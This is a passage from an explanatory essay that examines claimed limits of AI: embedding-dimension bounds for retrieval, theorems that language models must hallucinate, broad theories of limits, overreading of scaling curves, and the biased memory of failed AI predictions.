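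Most web search engines use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096. So no such model can return every set of 1,000 documents from a collection of ten billion with that margin, however well anyone trains it.

But the number of sets grows far faster than the dimension they require. Weller and colleagues count about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20 in a collection of 325,000 documents, yet their formula gives a minimum of only 89 dimensions for all of them. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for sets of k from n documents, a dimension proportional to k·log(n/k) is enough to get nearly the largest margin possible. Without a required margin, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents, though the scores may then differ by too little to be useful. For pairs from 50,000 documents,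 the known construction guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻²⁰.

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a made-up person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?". Exactly two documents answer each query. These pairs all come from the same 46 documents and include nearly all of the 1,035 pairs those documents can form. Single-vector models struggled to get 20% of the right documents into their top 100 results.

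*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey, cites this result as evidence for the bound. But at γ = 0.1 the formula requires only nine dimensions for every pair from all 50,000 documents, and the models had up to 4,096. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly instead of having a model produce them from text, 12 dimensions were enough for the version with only the 46 documents. They accept that the models' failure on this version suggests other weaknesses. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) notes that the theory doesn't imply that LIMIT needs a large dimension.

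In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors from two existing models and calculated, for each query, a vector that ranked the known right answers as high as possible. With these query vectors, search found at least 95% of the right documents on nearly all of 20 datasets. With the models' own query vectors, it rarely found more than half and often found less than a quarter. On LIMIT, a model with four billion parameters learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new ones. The document vectors could therefore support accurate search, but the models hadn't learned to turn new queries into the right vectors. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that different training might do better.

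They also prove that an easy task can be hard to learn, using an artificial search task based on parity. A small network could do the task perfectly, but a learner that sees only averages over its training data would need exponentially many averages to beat random guessing. Ordinary neural-network training counts as such a learner under some conditions. A learner that can look at individual examples can learn the task by solving a set of equations, and needs only about 2,000 examples for a vocabulary of 1,000 keywords. The proof therefore applies only to learning from averages.

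Several search methods escape the single-vector limit altogether:

- BM25, a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. It works like a vector with a separate number for every word in the vocabulary. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the 46 documents with synonyms, its score fell by 89%.
- A multi-vector model stores one vector for each token and matches each part of the query to the closest part of the document. After training on LIMIT queries, one such model found 99.8% of the right documents for new queries in Wikum and colleagues' test. It takes more storage and computation.
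- Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once and answered every query correctly. Reading a billion documents for each search would cost far too much, but a system can use a fast method to pick a few hundred candidates and have a model read those.

### Theorems that language models must hallucinate

A language model hallucinates when it states something plausible but false. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that every language model must hallucinate, under a particular definition. The paper treats a model as a program that gives one answer to each question, and the truth as a function that gives each question exactly one correct answer. By that definition, a model hallucinates if it still differs from the truth on at least one question, however long it trains.

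The proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. Given a list of all the models and a list of all the questions, one can choose the correct answer to question 1 so that model 1 gets it wrong, the answer to question 2 so that model 2 gets it wrong, and so on.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **yes** |
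| "Truth" | no | yes | no |

Every model is now wrong at least once. We can make each one wrong infinitely often by choosing a correct answer to question n that differs from the answers of models 1 to n, for every n. Model 30, for example, then gets question 30 and every later question wrong.

The proof shows that for every model there is some possible truth it would get wrong, but not that every model must be wrong about the actual world. Xu and colleagues argue that the second claim follows because their formal world is part of the real one. But they constructed the truth in the proof from the models' answers, and facts such as birthdays and capital cities don't depend on those answers. The theorem also applies to every other computer program, and to any person whose answers a computer could in principle reproduce.

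A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still make mistakes too rarely to matter. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question numbered above 30 makes a mistake about once in a billion questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* proves more generally that, with suitable training and enough good data, the probability of an error can be made as small as anyone likes.

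Xu and colleagues are more careful in their discussion than in their title. They grant that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering. They also grant that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge, because the theorem assumes the model learns only from examples of questions and answers. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, says instead that the theorem's conclusion, that hallucination is inevitable, extends directly to practical applications.

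A different theorem is more informative about real models because it gives a rate. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once is a good guide to how many never appear, and a model that imitates the text well will still state birthdays for people whose birthdays were not in it.

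Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this to other kinds of error. Mix true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and classify each as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Then

share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × share it misclassifies − two corrections.

The first correction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model misclassifies 10% of the statements and both corrections are tiny, at least about 20% of what it writes will be false.

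This bound is for a base model, before any later training. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it would be useless at predicting text, so pretraining doesn't produce it. Later training can teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same research, therefore lists the inevitability of hallucinations as a misconception. It compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

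| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The newer model makes about a third as many errors as the older one but ranks lower on a test that counts only right answers. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the hallucination that remains after later training to this kind of scoring, because a model that guesses earns more points than one that declines to answer. If the test subtracted one point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when its confidence was above 50%, and the newer model would score −4 and the older one −51.

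When a model abstains, a user who needs an answer doesn't get one. When GPT-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was still wrong 54% of the time. Looking things up avoids some of this trade-off. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis covers models that search, but a good search result helps the model tell the true birthday from the false ones, which lowers the misclassification rate and therefore the bound. The modest limit that remains is that neither a model nor a person can answer every question correctly if some of the necessary information is missing.

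### Two general theories of limits

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest recent claim, that scale can't overcome five limits: hallucination, poor use of long contexts, weak reasoning, fragile retrieval, and mismatches between text and images. It traces these limits to problems no program can solve, the finite capacity of models, and the shortage of examples.

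Their first theorem is the diagonal argument again, with the same weakness. The printed proof of the version with infinitely many errors also contains a slip. It makes the correct answer to question k differ from the answer given by model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof guarantees only one error per model. Xu and colleagues' construction avoids this problem, so the theorem is true.

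Another theorem concerns the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case, and Mohsin and colleagues show that any model that always answers yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. This is correct, and it covers every computable method. But they misapply it when they conclude that users' questions about whether a loop will end run into the same barrier. Many real loops just count to a fixed number, and programmers write loops that end even though they can't solve the halting problem either. A model can answer for the simple loops and say "I don't know" about the others.

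Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula, (m/ε²) × log(m/δ), for how many examples it takes to learn m unrelated yes-or-no facts, where ε is the tolerated error rate and δ is the chance of missing that target. If the examples are correct, this can't be a true minimum, because a learner that memorises everything makes no errors once it has seen each fact. For 1,000 facts, about 11,500 random examples give it a 99% chance of having seen them all, while the formula's requirement grows without limit as ε shrinks. The underlying point still holds, because nobody can work out an arbitrary fact without seeing it. But a database can store such facts, so the model doesn't have to learn them.

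The other limits depend more on current methods. Mohsin and colleagues attribute the poor use of long contexts partly to training that rarely includes long texts, and they suggest remedies, including different training schedules and different ways of selecting which tokens to attend to. A weakness with a known remedy may be serious, but it isn't a fundamental limit in the way the halting problem is. The paper's claim that failures "scale with capability" is also hard to reconcile with the SimpleQA results, in which the newer model was wrong far less often.

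Majumdar is more careful about which tasks have a limit. The "reliability ceiling" in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt removes:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. Suppose there are eight equally likely answers, which is three bits of uncertainty, and the prompt narrows them to four, which is two bits. The prompt has removed one of the three bits, so the ceiling is 1/3. No model of any size or design can extract more information from the prompt than it contains, and neither can a person.

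The prompt determines what counts as correct for proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs, so the ceiling is 1 and the theorem sets no limit. The ceiling may be lower for factual questions, but a search or a follow-up question can raise it. The only gap Majumdar finds that no extra information could close is in work such as creative writing, where success depends on taste.

R* is not a success rate. In the example it is a third, but the best possible guess is right only a quarter of the time. For creative writing, R* measures how well a model could reproduce one particular target, but a reader may like a different story just as much. A ceiling of 1 doesn't guarantee success either, because the theory ignores how much computation a task takes. For example, the product of two primes completely determines them, but if they are large enough, no published method for ordinary computers can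 find them in a feasible time.

Majumdar looks for evidence of ceilings in benchmarks where the top five models score similarly. Among these benchmarks, the best scores are nearly perfect in mathematics but mostly well below the maximum in writing. This fits the theory, but similar scores may only reflect a temporary weakness that the models share, as they did in the first results on ARC-AGI-3.

The paper also treats accumulated errors more carefully than LeCun's formula does. If each part of an output depends mainly on nearby parts, the total error stays below a fixed bound. If distant parts depend heavily on each other, the error can't fall below a certain level, but a perfect checker that periodically corrects the text can keep it small. Majumdar puts code in the first group, which seems generous, since one line of a program can depend on a definition thousands of lines earlier.

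### When a fitted curve looks like a guarantee

People who expect rapid progress can make the opposite mistake and treat a fitted curve as a guarantee of future results. The curve describes what happened under certain conditions, and the same questions about method, resources and measurement apply to it.

Sceptics can also read too much into a curve, as Weller and colleagues did. They adjusted vectors directly and recorded, for each dimension, how many documents the vectors could handle before training failed to separate every pair. A cubic formula fitted the results almost perfectly. They extended it from small vectors to 4,096 dimensions, got a limit of about 250 million documents, and concluded that even the largest vectors can't cover every pair in a web-scale collection. But Bangachev and colleagues cite a theorem showing that five dimensions are enough for all pairs from any number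 of documents if tiny margins are acceptable. The curve measured how well one training procedure worked. When Bangachev and colleagues used a different loss function, training succeeded with much smaller vectors.

Forecasts of AI progress carry the same risk. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in early 2026 and doubling it every 89 days gives more than 5,000 years of full-time work by the end of 2030. This might turn out to be right, but it is so far beyond what METR's tasks could measure that the forecast depends almost entirely on assuming that the trend will continue.

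A good fit is weak evidence for that assumption. Many processes follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. In the standard version, the percentage by which the curve falls short of a pure exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached, so the shortfall is 10% a tenth of the way up and 50% at halfway. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 was wide enough to hide a 50% shortfall. The data therefore can't rule out a ceiling just above the latest model, though they aren't evidence for one.

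Reading too much into a scaling curve can also waste compute. For two years after "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020), developers built models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) then corrected the ratio of model size to training text.

Even an accurate scaling law predicts only what loss a model would have if it were trained with, for example, ten times the parameters and ten times the text. It doesn't predict whether anyone will pay for that model, whether that much text exists, or which tasks the model will be able to do.

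### Why a list of failed predictions gives no failure rate

The failure of so many old claims of impossibility doesn't justify dismissing every new one, because failed predictions are much easier to remember than dull ones that came true. *Perceptrons* and the Lighthill report, for example, are famous partly because of what happened after them.

Suppose experts make 200 predictions that AI won't do some task within ten years, and 180 of them are right. If people remember half of the wrong predictions but only a twentieth of the right ones, they remember ten wrong predictions and nine right ones. The predictions then seem to be wrong more than half the time, when the true rate is 10%.

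If someone predicts that AI will never do a task, a machine can refute the prediction by doing the task, but only a proof can confirm it. A list of settled "never" predictions will therefore consist almost entirely of failures, even if most such predictions are true.

Optimistic forecasts about AI have failed too. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. There are many similar examples, but they are as poor a guide to the next optimistic forecast as failed pessimistic claims are to the next pessimistic one.

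A fairer test uses predictions collected before the results were known. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks for June 2022. On competition mathematics problems, they expected about 13% and the result was about 50%. On recognising images altered to fool the model, they expected about 70% and the result was about 67%. In a larger tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, forecasters with strong records gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it about 9%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

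In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. This is a reason to distrust confident dates from either side.

These studies suggest that forecasters have recently underestimated progress in mathematics, but the studies cover few questions, and none counts claims of impossibility. To measure how often such claims fail, someone would need to collect every one from a fixed source, such as one year's papers at a large conference, and check each after a set number of years. They would also need to count theorems separately from forecasts, and claims about one method separately from claims about all methods.
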